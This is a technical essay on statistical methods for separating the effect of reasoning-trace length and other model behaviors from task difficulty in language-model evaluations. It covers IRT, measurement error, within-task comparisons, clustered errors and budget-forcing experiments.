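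Neither joint model estimates the effect of length on success. *An Overview of Models for Response Times and Processes in Cognitive Tests* (De Boeck and Jeon, 2019) describes van der Linden's as a measurement model, not a process model. The assumption of conditional independence rules out a direct effect, so no γ connects the length of a run to its result. For a researcher studying the effect of length, the interesting part of the data is whatever violates this assumption.

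Some extensions allow for this leftover dependence. For example, *Unveiling local dependencies in accuracy and speed* (2026) assigns each answer to a faster or slower class. Xu and colleagues propose a similar approach for language models because some models write long, incorrect traces on hard problems, a pattern that doesn't fit a single correlation between ability and length.

### Difficulty and the path of hidden states

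Gjølbye and colleagues used IRT to study what happens inside a language model as it reasons. At each token, the model computes a hidden state, a list of thousands of numbers that can be treated as a point in space. Over a whole trace, these points form a path. They asked whether this path is more direct on harder problems, measuring directness as the straight-line distance from start to finish divided by the path's length.

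Here difficulty is the variable of interest and trace length is the confounder. Harder problems produce longer traces, and a path with more steps tends to be less direct for purely geometric reasons. The researchers first estimated Rasch difficulties from the 32 language models. Then, for each model they examined, they fitted a line predicting directness from the logarithm of trace length and correlated difficulty with the residuals.

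For six reasoning models on programming problems, the correction reversed the median correlation between difficulty and directness, from −0.73 to +0.41. For comparable models without reasoning training, the corrected median was −0.04. The difference between the two groups was smaller on mathematics problems (+0.05 against −0.11) and almost absent on logic problems (+0.26 against +0.24).

The strength of this evidence depends on the form of the correction. The researchers tried three alternatives to their logarithmic line. One gave nearly the same results for directness, but results from the other two correlated with the original ones at about 0 and −0.62. The gap between reasoning models and the others on programming problems remained, though its size varied. Any adjustment, including one for difficulty, removes only the kind of relationship that the researcher specifies, so a straight-line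 correction for a curved relationship leaves some of the confounding in place.

### Whether labels show what is hard for a model

A researcher could use an existing label, such as an expert's rating or the size of the correct solution, instead of fitting an IRT model. These labels are easy to obtain and don't depend on the models' results. But a task that is hard for a person may not be hard for a language model, and vice versa.

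In Mehtiyev and Assunção's study of 19 coding agents, for example, none of the agents solved 55 of the 500 software-repair tasks. Twelve of those 55 needed only a change of at most ten lines in a single file. Human annotators had estimated that four of the twelve would take under 15 minutes and the other eight between 15 minutes and an hour.

Patch size could not explain the failures. The twelve unsolved tasks needed 4.75 changed lines on average, and 25 similarly small tasks that every agent solved needed 3.76, a difference well within what chance could produce. The researchers compared 90 features of the tasks and found five that differed at the 5% significance level, but chance alone would produce four or five. The strongest difference is harder to dismiss as chance. The correct patch had to make 2.42 failing tests pass on average in the unsolved tasks, compared with 1.24 in the solved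 ones.

One of the twelve tasks was to fix a bug in matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. On high-resolution screens, the library doubles a figure's resolution. The bug caused it to save the doubled value, so the resolution doubled again every time a user saved and reloaded the figure. The correct patch is three lines long. The best agent failed all twelve tasks, even though it found the right file in every one and edited that file in ten. Mehtiyev and Assunção attribute the failures to gaps in the agents' knowledge of the subject and of how the software is structured.

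Kordi and colleagues found that human measures of difficulty are unreliable more generally. The number of reasoning steps in the solution correlated with IRT difficulty at 0.49 on grade-school mathematics, but at −0.08 on competition mathematics. The length of the correct answer correlated with it at 0.56 on competition mathematics and at −0.28 on a broad multiple-choice exam. A researcher who adjusted for answer length on that exam would treat some easier questions as harder ones.

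Supporters of IRT can reply that these failures are a reason to estimate difficulty from the models' own results. A task that 19 agents fail gets a high difficulty, even if its patch is small. But the results can't show why the agents failed. A task with a test that rejects correct patches would look the same in the table.

### Difficulty that differs between models

The Rasch model gives each item a single difficulty, so if item A is harder than item B for one language model, it is harder for all of them. But language models have different strengths, so an item's single difficulty can be wrong for any particular language model.

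Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, studied 1,348 language models on 5,761 items from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning puzzles. Two 70-billion-parameter models, OpenBuddy and Smaug, differed by only seven correct answers in total, but OpenBuddy was better at questions about adjective order and Smaug was better at logical deduction.

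The researchers used a latent space item response model (LSIRM), which adds a distance to the Rasch model:

$$\log \frac{P(\text{correct})}{1 - P(\text{correct})} = \theta_j + \beta_i - \lVert z_j - w_i \rVert$$

Here β<sub>i</sub> is the item's easiness. The model places each language model at a point *z<sub>j</sub>* and each item at a point *w<sub>i</sub>* on a map, and the last term is the distance between them. If ability and easiness are both 1, a language model has an 82% chance of success at a distance of 0.5 from the item and a 50% chance at a distance of 2.

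Some of the differences on this map reflected which answer was correct more than what the question was about. Items close together often had the same answer, such as "Yes" or "No". In one task, two versions of a 7-billion-parameter model had nearly equal total scores, but one did about 30 percentage points better than the other when the correct option was A and about 35 points worse when it was C. So an item can be easy for a language model because the model tends to pick the option that is correct.

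Such differences matter for confounding because they can affect behavior as well as success. *Conditional Dependence between Response Time and Accuracy* (Bolsinova, Tijmstra and colleagues, 2017) makes this point about human test takers. An item that is unusually hard for one person will probably also take that person longer. Slow answers will then be wrong more often, even after adjusting for the person's overall ability and the item's overall difficulty.

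The same would happen with a language model that is weak at logical deduction. On deduction questions, it might write longer traces and fail more often than its ability predicts. The regression would attribute the extra failures to length, because its difficulty term doesn't account for this model's weakness. Bolsinova and colleagues also list causes that work in the other direction, such as extra care on some items, which makes answers slower but more accurate. The remaining correlation between length and success therefore combines opposing effects, and its sign doesn't identify the cause.

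A researcher can include the distance term in the regression, or estimate difficulty separately for each kind of task. The most direct solution is to measure difficulty for the particular language model by running it on each task several times. This costs more than using a leaderboard and makes the next objection more serious.

### Estimating difficulty from the outcomes it should explain

IRT estimates difficulty from successes and failures, which are also what the researcher wants to explain. In the extreme case, there is one run per task from a single language model, and the researcher calls every failed task hard and every solved task easy. All runs at the same "difficulty" then have the same outcome, so the adjusted effect of any behavior is zero by construction. The problem is weaker, but still present, when each run is only one of many used to estimate a task's difficulty.

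The usual remedy is leave-one-out estimation, in which the researcher analyzes one language model's runs using difficulties estimated from all the others. Gjølbye and colleagues tested how much this would matter by refitting their difficulties 32 times, each time without one of the models. The ranking of the problems hardly changed, and the lowest rank correlation with the full version was 0.99. With so many models, no single one had much influence on the estimates, but each would have much more in a table with three or four models.

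Leaving out single runs instead of whole models when estimating difficulty can create a new bias. Suppose a model attempts a task twice, succeeding once and failing once. If the researcher judges the difficulty of each run by the result of the other, the same task gets a 0% pass rate for the successful run and a 100% pass rate for the failed run, so it looks harder for the run that succeeded. It is safer to estimate a task's difficulty from a separate batch of runs and use that value for every run of that task in the analysis.

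Leave-one-out estimation also doesn't help when all the models share a harmful behavior. Suppose some tasks lead every model into a long, fruitless search, and the search itself causes the failures. The other models' failures raise the estimated difficulty of these tasks, so adjusting for it hides part of the harm the researcher is trying to measure. This happens because difficulty estimated from results includes the effects of what the models did, unlike features of the task that exist before the run begins.

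### Errors in the measure of difficulty

Even an unbiased estimate of difficulty contains noise, and adjusting for a noisy measure removes only part of the confounding. We can calculate how much remains. Suppose a behavior *X*, such as trace length, has a correlation of 0.7 with true difficulty, and the outcome *Y* has a correlation of −0.7 with it. If *X* and *Y* have no other connection, their correlation is 0.7 × (−0.7) = −0.49.

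The researcher can't observe true difficulty and uses a proxy *Z* instead. The reliability of the proxy is the share of its variance that comes from true difficulty and not from noise. With a reliability of 0.8, the correlation between the proxy and true difficulty is √0.8 = 0.894. The proxy therefore has a correlation of 0.7 × 0.894 = 0.626 with the behavior and −0.626 with the outcome. The partial correlation, which is the correlation between *X* and *Y* after adjusting for *Z*, is

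$$r_{XY \cdot Z} = \frac{r_{XY} - r_{XZ}\, r_{YZ}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{XZ}^2)(1 - r_{YZ}^2)}} = \frac{-0.49 + 0.392}{1 - 0.392} \approx -0.16$$

The behavior has no effect, but it still appears harmful after the adjustment. In a dataset of 9,374 independent runs, a correlation of −0.16 would be more than 15 standard errors from zero, so a significance test would not prevent this mistake.

Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, illustrate the same problem with ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths, which both increase on hot days. They simulated 120 days on which people rated how hot it felt, with a reliability of 0.4. Sales and deaths had a correlation of 0.49, which fell only to 0.33 after adjusting for the ratings, but to −0.02 after adjusting for the actual temperature. When they repeated the simulation 10,000 times,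 the link was still statistically significant after adjusting for the ratings 92% of the time.

Collecting more data makes these false findings more common, as it did in the simulated intensive-care studies. With 30,000 observations, a reliability of 0.8 and correlations of only 0.2 with the confounder, Westfall and Yarkoni calculate a false-positive rate of 25%, instead of the 5% expected at the usual threshold. With a reliability of 0.4, the rate is 76%.

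Human labels do badly by this standard. In Gjølbye and colleagues' data, the problems' official ratings, levels and sizes correlated with IRT difficulty at 0.42 to 0.56. If IRT difficulty were the true confounder, these labels would have reliabilities of roughly 0.18 to 0.31, and adjusting for them would weaken the correlation only from −0.49 to between −0.44 and −0.40.

A model's own pass rate can be much more reliable, depending on the number of runs. Suppose that true pass rates are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. Their variance is then 1/12, and the average sampling variance of a pass rate based on *n* runs is 1/(6*n*). The reliability is therefore

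$$\frac{1/12}{1/12 + 1/(6n)} = \frac{n}{n+2}$$

Applied to the same example, this shows how many separate runs per task the researcher would need:

| Runs per task used to estimate difficulty | Reliability | Correlation left after adjusting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no adjustment) | 0 | −0.49 |
| 1 | 0.33 | −0.39 |
| 2 | 0.50 | −0.32 |
| 8 | 0.80 | −0.16 |
| 38 | 0.95 | −0.05 |

Westfall and Yarkoni recommend structural equation models, which treat the observed measure as true difficulty plus noise and estimate the relationships with true difficulty. In the example, this means dividing 0.626 by √0.8, which recovers the original 0.7 and brings the partial correlation to zero. The correction requires a good estimate of the measure's reliability. If the researcher assumed 0.9 when the true value was 0.8, a correlation of about −0.10 would remain.

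The researcher also has to know which models a difficulty measure is reliable for. Results from thousands of language models can give a very precise estimate of how hard a task is for the average model, but a noisy estimate of how hard it is for the model under study. Running that model repeatedly on each task avoids this problem, but a researcher who has eight runs of each task can also compare runs of the same task directly, without estimating difficulty.

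## The case for comparing repeated runs of the same task

When a model attempts one question eight times and answers it correctly five times, difficulty can't explain why those five attempts succeeded and the other three failed, because the question was equally hard each time. Its subject, its wording and any mistake in its answer key also stayed the same. Comparing runs of the same task therefore controls for every feature of the task, including those nobody thought to measure, whereas adjusting for difficulty controls only for what the difficulty measure captures.

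Repeated runs of the same task differ because a language model usually picks each token at random from a set of likely candidates. In *Capable but Unreliable*, Lee (2026) bases a causal argument on this randomness. Lee compares an agent's successful and failed runs of the same task, and argues that this comparison holds capability and difficulty constant, so only chance can separate the successes from the failures.

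### Subtracting each task's average

An invented example with two questions and eight runs shows how the comparison works.

| | Run lengths (thousands of tokens) | Outcomes (1 = correct) | Average length | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy question | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 3.5 | 75% |
| Hard question | 8, 9, 10, 11 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 9.5 | 25% |

A straight line through all eight runs has a slope of −0.037, so success appears to fall by 3.7 percentage points with every additional thousand tokens. To hold the question fixed, the researcher subtracts each question's average length from its lengths and its average outcome from its outcomes. The lengths become −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5 for both questions. The outcomes become −0.75, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.25 for the easy question and −0.25, −0.25, −0.25 and 0.75 for the hard one. The slope through these values is

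$$\beta_{\text{within}} = \frac{\sum_{i,r} (x_{ir} - \bar{x}_i)(y_{ir} - \bar{y}_i)}{\sum_{i,r} (x_{ir} - \bar{x}_i)^2} = \frac{1.5 + 1.5}{5 + 5} = 0.30$$

where *x<sub>ir</sub>* and *y<sub>ir</sub>* are the length and outcome of run *r* on task *i*. Within a question, an additional thousand tokens goes with a success rate 30 points higher. A linear regression with a separate term for each task (task fixed effects) gives exactly the same slope. Feng and colleagues used this method on their 16 traces per question, correlating what was left of length and correctness after the subtraction.

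The subtracted averages give the between-task slope. From the easy question to the hard one, average length rises by 6 and the success rate falls by 0.5, so this slope is −0.5 / 6 = −0.083. The pooled slope is an average of the within-task slope, 0.30, and the between-task slope, each weighted by its share of the variation in length. Here 12% of that variation is within tasks and 88% is between them, so the pooled slope is 0.12 × 0.30 + 0.88 × (−0.083) = −0.037.

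The economist Yair Mundlak showed in 1978 how to get both slopes from one regression, by adding each task's average behavior as a second variable:

$$y_{ir} = \alpha + \beta\, x_{ir} + \delta\, \bar{x}_i + \text{error}$$

The coefficient β is the within-task slope, and β + δ is the between-task slope. In the example, β is 0.30 and δ is −0.383. If δ were zero, the two slopes would be equal and pooling the tasks would not distort the estimated slope, so an estimate of δ far from zero is a reason to distrust the pooled comparison.

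Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, applied this within-task comparison to 4,091 attempts by people at 400 visual puzzles, with the logarithm of time as the outcome and correctness as the explanatory variable. The within-puzzle slope was +0.24, so people spent about 27% longer on successful attempts than on failed attempts at the same puzzle. The between-puzzle slope was −0.54, because people solved the easier puzzles faster and more often. In the raw data the two effects nearly canceled, so time seemed almost unrelated to success.

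### Outcomes that are only right or wrong

A straight line fitted to success and failure can predict impossible success rates. In the eight-run example, it predicts 120% for the easy question's longest run. Logistic regression avoids this, but if every task has its own term, the researcher has to estimate each term from only a few runs, and the errors distort the estimate of γ, the coefficient of the behavior. With two runs per task, the estimate of γ is twice as large as it should be.

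Conditional logistic regression removes the task terms instead of estimating them. It takes the number of successes on each task as given and asks which runs they were. One of the four easy runs failed. If length has no effect, each of the four was equally likely to be the failure, but if long runs succeed more often, it was most likely the shortest. In general, for a task with *k<sub>i</sub>* successes,

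$$P(y_{i1}, \dots, y_{in} \mid k_i) = \frac{\exp\left(\gamma \sum_r x_{ir}\, y_{ir}\right)}{\sum_{d} \exp\left(\gamma \sum_r x_{ir}\, d_r\right)}$$

where *d* runs over every way of distributing *k<sub>i</sub>* successes among the task's runs. Difficulty doesn't appear in the formula because it would multiply the top and every term at the bottom by the same factor. A computer then searches for the γ that makes the product over all tasks as large as possible.

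In the eight-run example, no finite γ fits best, because every successful run is longer than every failed run on the same question, and so a larger γ always fits better. If the easy question's failed run had been the one with 3,000 tokens, the estimate would be 1.01, so each additional thousand tokens would multiply the odds of success by about 2.75.

A common alternative is a random-intercept model, which treats the task terms as draws from a bell curve. It can use every task, including ones the AI model always or never solves. But it assumes that the task terms are unrelated to the behavior, and confounding by difficulty violates that assumption. In effect, the linear version subtracts only part of each task's average. If the task terms in the example varied as much as the random error within tasks, the estimated slope would be +0.07 instead of +0.30. It would be +0.19 with 16 runs per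 question in the same proportions, and +0.27 with 100 runs.

Random intercepts are therefore safe only when each task has many runs or the model includes Mundlak's task averages. Feng and colleagues fitted a random-intercept model as a second check. Wherever their fixed-effects correlation was significant, this model gave a significant coefficient with the same sign.

### Ways to compare runs within a task

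A single slope can miss a curved relationship. If a question's medium-length runs are the most accurate, the slope may be close to zero even though length matters. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (Su, Healey and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by ranking ten answers to each question from shortest to longest and calculating the accuracy at each rank. Every question contributes one answer to every rank, so all ranks have the same mix of question difficulty. Questions that the model always or never answers correctly add the same amount to the accuracy at each rank, which flattens the curve without changing its shape.

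A researcher can also split each task's runs at their median length. In the eight-run example, the shorter halves succeed in one of four runs and the longer halves in three of four. The split discards information about how much longer the long runs are, but it works for properties that only a group of runs can have, such as how inconsistent a model's errors are. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) uses this split to study that inconsistency, sampling at least 30 answers to most questions and comparing the group above each question's median length with the group below it.

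When runs of the same task are compared by length, the scale should not depend on which runs succeeded. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) measures each trace's length in standard deviations from the mean length of the *correct* traces for that question. If a question has only two correct traces, both always lie the same number of standard deviations from their mean, so any trace farther out must be wrong. Accuracy can then appear to fall at extreme lengths even if length has no effect. Using all of the question's traces to set the scale avoids this problem.

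When a dataset has only one run per model on each task, researchers can still compare different models on the same task. Mehtiyev and Assunção did this with their 19 coding agents, comparing the average length of the successful runs on each task with that of the failed runs. This holds the task fixed but not the agent, and the agents' success rates ranged from 15.1% to 79.2%.

Pooling different models' runs on the same task can create a correlation of its own. Suppose a strong model always writes 10,000 tokens on a task and solves it in 8 of 10 runs, while a weak model always writes 5,000 and solves it in 2 of 10. The within-task slope is +0.12 in success rate per thousand tokens, even if length has no effect on success. Adding a term for each model removes differences in overall ability, but not a model's particular strength at, say, logical deduction. Only comparing repeated runs of the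 same model on the same task removes both. Mehtiyev and Assunção also compared each agent's own successes and failures, but they did so across tasks, so difficulty can still confound the comparison.

When a study has only one model and one run per task, the closest substitute for comparing repeated runs is matching. The researcher pairs each successful run with a failed run on another task of similar estimated difficulty, then compares the behaviors. The difficulty estimates should preferably come from other models' results. Matching doesn't assume that difficulty has a linear effect. It also shows which runs have no counterpart, such as successes on tasks harder than any the model failed, where a regression would extrapolate.

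However, matching is only as good as the difficulty estimate. In the earlier example, where the estimate had a reliability of 0.8, pairing tasks with identical estimates would leave the same false correlation of −0.16 as adjusting for the estimates. Matching on a poor proxy, such as the patch size of a software-repair task, can pair tasks that every agent solves with tasks that no agent solves.

### Only contested tasks count

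If a model always or never solves a task, its runs on that task can't be used to compare successes with failures. Repeated sampling requires many runs, and much of that computation goes to tasks like these. Feng and colleagues generated about 8,000 traces for each of their ten models, then dropped every question where a model's answers were all correct or all incorrect. In Lee's data, 22 models attempted 108 tasks three times each. Of the 2,286 model-task pairs with all three runs, 65% always failed and 12.5% always succeeded, leaving 22.5% to analyze. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, found that the share with both successes and failures ranged from 22% to 41% across five collections of agent runs.

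Whether a task counts as contested depends partly on the number of runs. If the true chance of success is *q*, the probability of seeing both outcomes in *r* runs is

$$1 - q^r - (1-q)^r$$

If a model solves a task 90% of the time, the chance of seeing both a success and a failure is 27% with three runs, 65% with ten and 81% with sixteen. In a study of several models, the chance also depends on which models are included. In Mehtiyev and Assunção's study of 19 agents, some agents solved the task and others failed on 416 of 500 tasks, or 83%, largely because strong agents solved tasks that weak ones didn't.

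Researchers can save money by running every task a few times and then adding runs only where the results are mixed. Some of those tasks will turn out to be ones where the model nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails. Bulut took 148 starting points, some partway through a trace, from which a model had succeeded in one to three of four attempts. Four new attempts from each starting point gave mixed results again in only 58% of cases.

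Dropping uncontested tasks also exaggerates differences in percentage points. In the first worked example, short runs succeeded 90% of the time on easy tasks and long runs 95%. Suppose each of many such tasks has one short and one long run. Only the long run succeeds on 0.10 × 0.95 = 9.5% of them, and only the short run on 0.90 × 0.05 = 4.5%. Among these contested tasks, the long run succeeds on 68% and the short run on 32%, a gap of 36 points instead of 5. The odds ratio does not change, because 9.5 / 4.5 = 2.1 is also the odds ratio across all the easy tasks. This is a good reason to prefer conditional logistic regression when there are few runs per task.

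Keeping the uncontested tasks in a linear regression shifts the estimate in the other direction. If the eight-run example had a third question that the model always solved, in runs of 1, 2, 3 and 4 thousand tokens, the within-task slope would fall from 0.30 to 0.20. The slope of 0.20 describes all three questions, while 0.30 describes only the two contested ones.

These methods can't show what would happen on tasks the model never solves, which may be the ones a developer most wants to improve. They also cover only the lengths the model produced on its own. The runs on the easy question ranged from 2,000 to 5,000 tokens, so they can't show whether 10,000 would help.

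### Counting tasks, not runs

Running each of 500 tasks 16 times gives fewer than 8,000 independent observations. In the extreme case where all runs of a task end the same way, the data contain only 500 independent results, and a standard error for the success rate that treats the runs as independent would be a quarter of the correct size.

Much of the current guidance on this problem goes back to Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. For related scores, Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which add the covariance between scores in the same group:

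$$SE_{\text{clustered}} = \sqrt{SE^2 + \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_c \sum_i \sum_{j \neq i} (s_{ic} - \bar{s})(s_{jc} - \bar{s})}$$

Here *SE* is the ordinary standard error, *n* is the total number of scores, and *s<sub>ic</sub>* is score *i* in group *c*. On a reading test with several questions about each passage, the clustered error was about three times the ordinary one. When a model answers each question several times, Miller recommends averaging the scores for each question and calculating the error from those averages. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors in typical evaluations are 40% to 60% too small.

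Subtracting each task's average removes much of the dependence between runs, but not all of it. If length helps on some tasks and hurts on others, the runs of a task still deviate from the common slope together. The error of the within-task slope should therefore be clustered by task as well:

$$SE(\beta_{\text{within}}) = \frac{\sqrt{\sum_i \left(\sum_r (x_{ir} - \bar{x}_i)\, e_{ir}\right)^2}}{\sum_{i,r} (x_{ir} - \bar{x}_i)^2}$$

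where *e<sub>ir</sub>* is the part of the outcome that the task's average and the slope don't explain. This formula needs many tasks. In the eight-run example it gives an error of exactly zero, because both questions happen to have a slope of 0.30.

A bootstrap estimates the error by resampling the data and repeating the analysis on each new sample. It should resample whole tasks with all their runs, as is done in *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluations. To test whether there is any relationship, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues shuffled the outcomes among runs of the same model on the same task. The eight-run example has 4 × 4 = 16 possible arrangements, and only the actual one gives a slope as high as 0.30. If there were no relationship, chance would produce that slope one time in 16, so the example is weak evidence even though the slope is steep.

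Holding tasks fixed also makes comparisons between two models, or two versions of a prompt, more precise. Miller recommends calculating the standard error from the difference in score on each question, which cancels the variation in difficulty that both conditions share. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calculated the benefit for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. With one answer per problem, two models must differ by about 11 percentage points to be significantly different in an unpaired comparison, and by about 8 in a paired one. Averaging many answers to each problem lowers the paired figure to between 2 and 4 points.

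*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), more recent guidance from the US standards agency NIST, compares simple averages with mixed models, which include random-intercept models. Mixed models also estimate how hard each item is and how much of the variation comes from the items. According to *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026), random-intercept models and Miller's clustered errors agree when scores are equally correlated in every group. When the correlation varies between groups, Miller's formula still estimates the correct variance, while the random-intercept model only approximates it.

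### Differences between runs of the same task

Runs of one model on one task can still differ in their settings. Feng and colleagues generated most models' 16 traces at four different temperatures. Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is, so it could affect both length and accuracy. Hägele and colleagues gave the model a different random set of worked examples with each attempt at a multiple-choice question, and an unhelpful set might both lengthen the reasoning and cause mistakes. Researchers can prevent this confounding by keeping the settings constant or by comparing only runs with the same settings.

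They can't keep constant what happens by chance during the run. A model might misread the question in its first few lines, then write a long, confused trace and give a wrong answer:

trace length ← early misreading → failure

Runs with long traces would then fail more often within the task even if length did no harm. Lee's causal claim depends on the random draws behind a run being unrelated to the task's potential outcomes. This is plausible, since the computer generates the random numbers without reference to the task. But the same draws determine the misreading, the length of the trace and the answer, so the length is not randomly assigned.

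## The case for changing the behavior experimentally

A researcher can assign trace length at random. Before each run, the model is randomly assigned to reason briefly or at length, and the researcher compares the success rates of the two groups. Supporters of this approach hold that only an imposed change shows what a behavior does, because the causes of behavior that a model produces by itself may also affect the outcome.

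### What random assignment achieves

The result of the toss doesn't depend on how hard the task is, how someone worded it or how capable the model is. The toss therefore takes over from difficulty as the cause of length:

coin toss → trace length → failure ← task difficulty

Difficulty still causes failures, but it can no longer produce a correlation between length and failure, because hard tasks are about equally common in both groups. The same goes for causes that nobody has measured or thought of. A model that misreads the question in one run out of ten will do so about equally often in both groups, unless the required length changes how the model reads. Any additional misreadings are then part of the effect of length.

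If a coin toss decided the length of each run in the first worked example, about 50 of the 100 easy runs and about 50 of the 100 hard ones would be long. The expected success rates would then be 62.5% for long runs and 55% for short ones. Reweighting gave the same figures, but randomization doesn't require knowing which tasks are hard.

The groups still differ by chance. With 100 runs in each, the standard error of the difference is about 7 percentage points, so the experiment could easily miss a real effect of 7.5 points. Detecting it four times out of five would take about 670 runs per group. About 350 per group are enough if the researcher runs every task equally often under both conditions and compares runs within tasks.

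Random assignment balances task difficulty between the groups only if the researcher keeps every run in its assigned group. If the researcher discards runs that reach the token limit, most of the discarded runs will be long runs on hard tasks, so the remaining long runs will have easier tasks, on average, than the short ones.

Unlike adjustment, an experiment can also settle whether output length is a confounder or a mediator. *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026) looked for signs that models reason without being asked to, and adjusted each sign for output length. The paper acknowledges that this adjustment removes part of the real signal if hidden reasoning makes outputs longer, and that only changing the length directly would distinguish a mediator from a confounder.

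### Forcing a model to stop or continue

A reasoning model writes a special marker between its trace and its answer. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) used this marker to control the trace's length, a method they call budget forcing. To shorten a trace, they insert the marker once the trace reaches a set number of tokens. To lengthen it, they stop the model from writing the marker and insert the word "Wait" instead.

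The comparison of budget forcing with other ways of varying length used one 32-billion-parameter model and the 30 problems of AIME24, a mathematics competition. The slope in this table is the average change in accuracy as length increases, and only its sign and relative size matter here.

| How length varied | Evaluations within the intended length | Slope | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget forcing | 100% | +15 | 56.7% |
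| Token limit stated in the prompt | 40% | −24 | 40.0% |
| Step limit stated in the prompt | 60% | +3 | 36.7% |
| Prompt to think briefly or at length | 50% | +25 | 36.7% |
| Sampling until a run happened to be short enough | 100% | −35 | 40.0% |

Accuracy rose with length when Muennighoff and colleagues forced the length, but fell with length when they selected runs by the length the model had chosen. Difficulty can't explain the decline, because accuracy at every length limit was measured on all 30 problems. In one example, the model solved a problem under a limit of 4,000 tokens but not under 8,000. The shorter run went straight to the right approach, while the longer one kept backtracking. They suggest that short runs tend to be those that were on the right track from the start. Comparing runs on the same task doesn't remove this kind of confounding.

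The positive slope is weaker evidence that more thinking helps, because some of the budgets cut traces off before the model had finished, so the slope partly reflects the harm done by interrupting. Forcing the model to continue past the point where it would have stopped raised accuracy from 50% to 57%, or two more problems out of 30.

Budget forcing holds the model and the task fixed, but it changes more than the length of the reasoning, because the inserted "Wait" also works as an instruction to check. In one of the paper's examples, the model counts two r's in "raspberry" and tries to stop. After "Wait" is inserted, it rereads the question and counts three. Blocking the end-of-thinking marker twice without inserting anything gave 90.2% accuracy on MATH-500, compared with 93.0% when "Wait" was inserted each time.

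Repeated forcing can also push a model into text it would rarely write otherwise. Muennighoff and colleagues saw repetitive loops, and *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) rotated through phrases such as "Alternatively" and "But hold on" to prevent them. In *The Markovian Thinker* (2025), forcing a 1.5-billion-parameter model to continue raised its average trace length from about 17,000 to 25,000 tokens, while its accuracy on AIME24 fell steadily.

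Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Does Thinking More always Help?*, found that accuracy rose and then fell as they made the model reason for longer. In one setting, it went from 82.2% at an average of 385 tokens to 87.3% at 1,100, then down to 70.3% at 15,980. The model's answers also became more random as the number of forced continuations grew, which they argue explains both the rise and the fall. If they are right, the experiment measures the effect of added randomness as much as the effect of added reasoning.

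In another version, they gave every trace exactly the same number of tokens, with budgets ranging from 256 to 16,384. This alters some traces much more than others. A budget of 16,384 tokens may suit a competition problem, but on a grade-school problem that the model would finish in 400 tokens, the model must be forced to continue many times to reach that length.

### Cutting a trace or replacing a sentence

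Instead of changing the length of the whole trace, a researcher can cut it at some point and see what the model does from there. This keeps the question and the text before the cut fixed. The researcher can either force an immediate answer or let the model continue. (Cutting traces is also a way to test whether written reasoning is faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model reached its answer.)

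Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, cut the reasoning traces of five models into tenths and made the models answer after each tenth. Accuracy was 18 to 33 percentage points higher with the full trace than with no trace. Yet in the same data, the models were more accurate on questions with shorter traces. The researchers suggest that models write more when they are struggling, though they could not control for difficulty.

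To separate the effect of length from that of content, they replaced each partial trace with other text of the same length. Compared with no trace, random tokens changed accuracy by −3.9 to +4.2 points, and a trace from a different question changed it by −18.4 to +3.0 points. The original tokens in shuffled order raised accuracy by 0.3 to 10.8 points. Most of the benefit therefore came from the trace's content.

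Forcing a model to answer can itself cause errors. Qwen3-8B's accuracy dropped when it received the last tenth of its trace. In 27% of its traces, the model had used a formatting command for final answers, which made it more likely to choose option A when it had to reply with a single letter.

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, changed one sentence at a time in a model's reasoning. They tested a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model on 1,000 mathematics problems and chose ten that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. For each problem, they took one correct and one incorrect trace. For each sentence in a trace, they sampled 100 continuations that kept the sentence and 100 that started just before it, so the model wrote a new sentence in its place. From the second group, they used only continuations whose new sentence had a different meaning from the original.

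Suppose 70% of the continuations with the original sentence reach the right answer, compared with 40% of those with a different one. The sentence then raises the chance of success by 30 points. Bogdan and colleagues compared the whole distribution of answers, using a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another (the Kullback–Leibler divergence):

$$\text{importance}(S_i) = D_{\text{KL}}\big[\,p(A' \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\,\big\|\,p(A)\,\big]$$

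Here *S<sub>i</sub>* is the original sentence and *T<sub>i</sub>* is its replacement. The final answer is *A* with the original sentence and *A′* with the replacement, and ≉ means the two sentences differ in meaning.

This design is close to a randomized experiment. Both groups share everything up to the sentence, including any early misreading, and which sentence comes next depends only on random sampling. But a new sentence changes everything after it, including the trace's length, so the method measures the sentence's total effect.

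When the researchers forced the model to answer after each sentence, calculations appeared most important, but sentences that made a plan or expressed doubt mattered more when they let it continue. This may be because the model would usually have done the calculations anyway.

### Limiting tools and asking for checks

With agents, a researcher can pick runs at random and either limit the number of tool calls or require at least one call before the answer. Both changes hold the task fixed, but a limit also reduces the information available to the agent, and an agent told about the limit may plan differently from the start. A required call may be pointless, such as a search for something already in the prompt.

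A limit affects only the runs that would have exceeded it. Suppose that 30% of runs would use more than 20 calls, and an unannounced limit of 20 lowers the success rate over all runs by 3 percentage points. The other 70% are unaffected, so the success rate among the affected runs falls by 3 / 0.30 = 10 percentage points.

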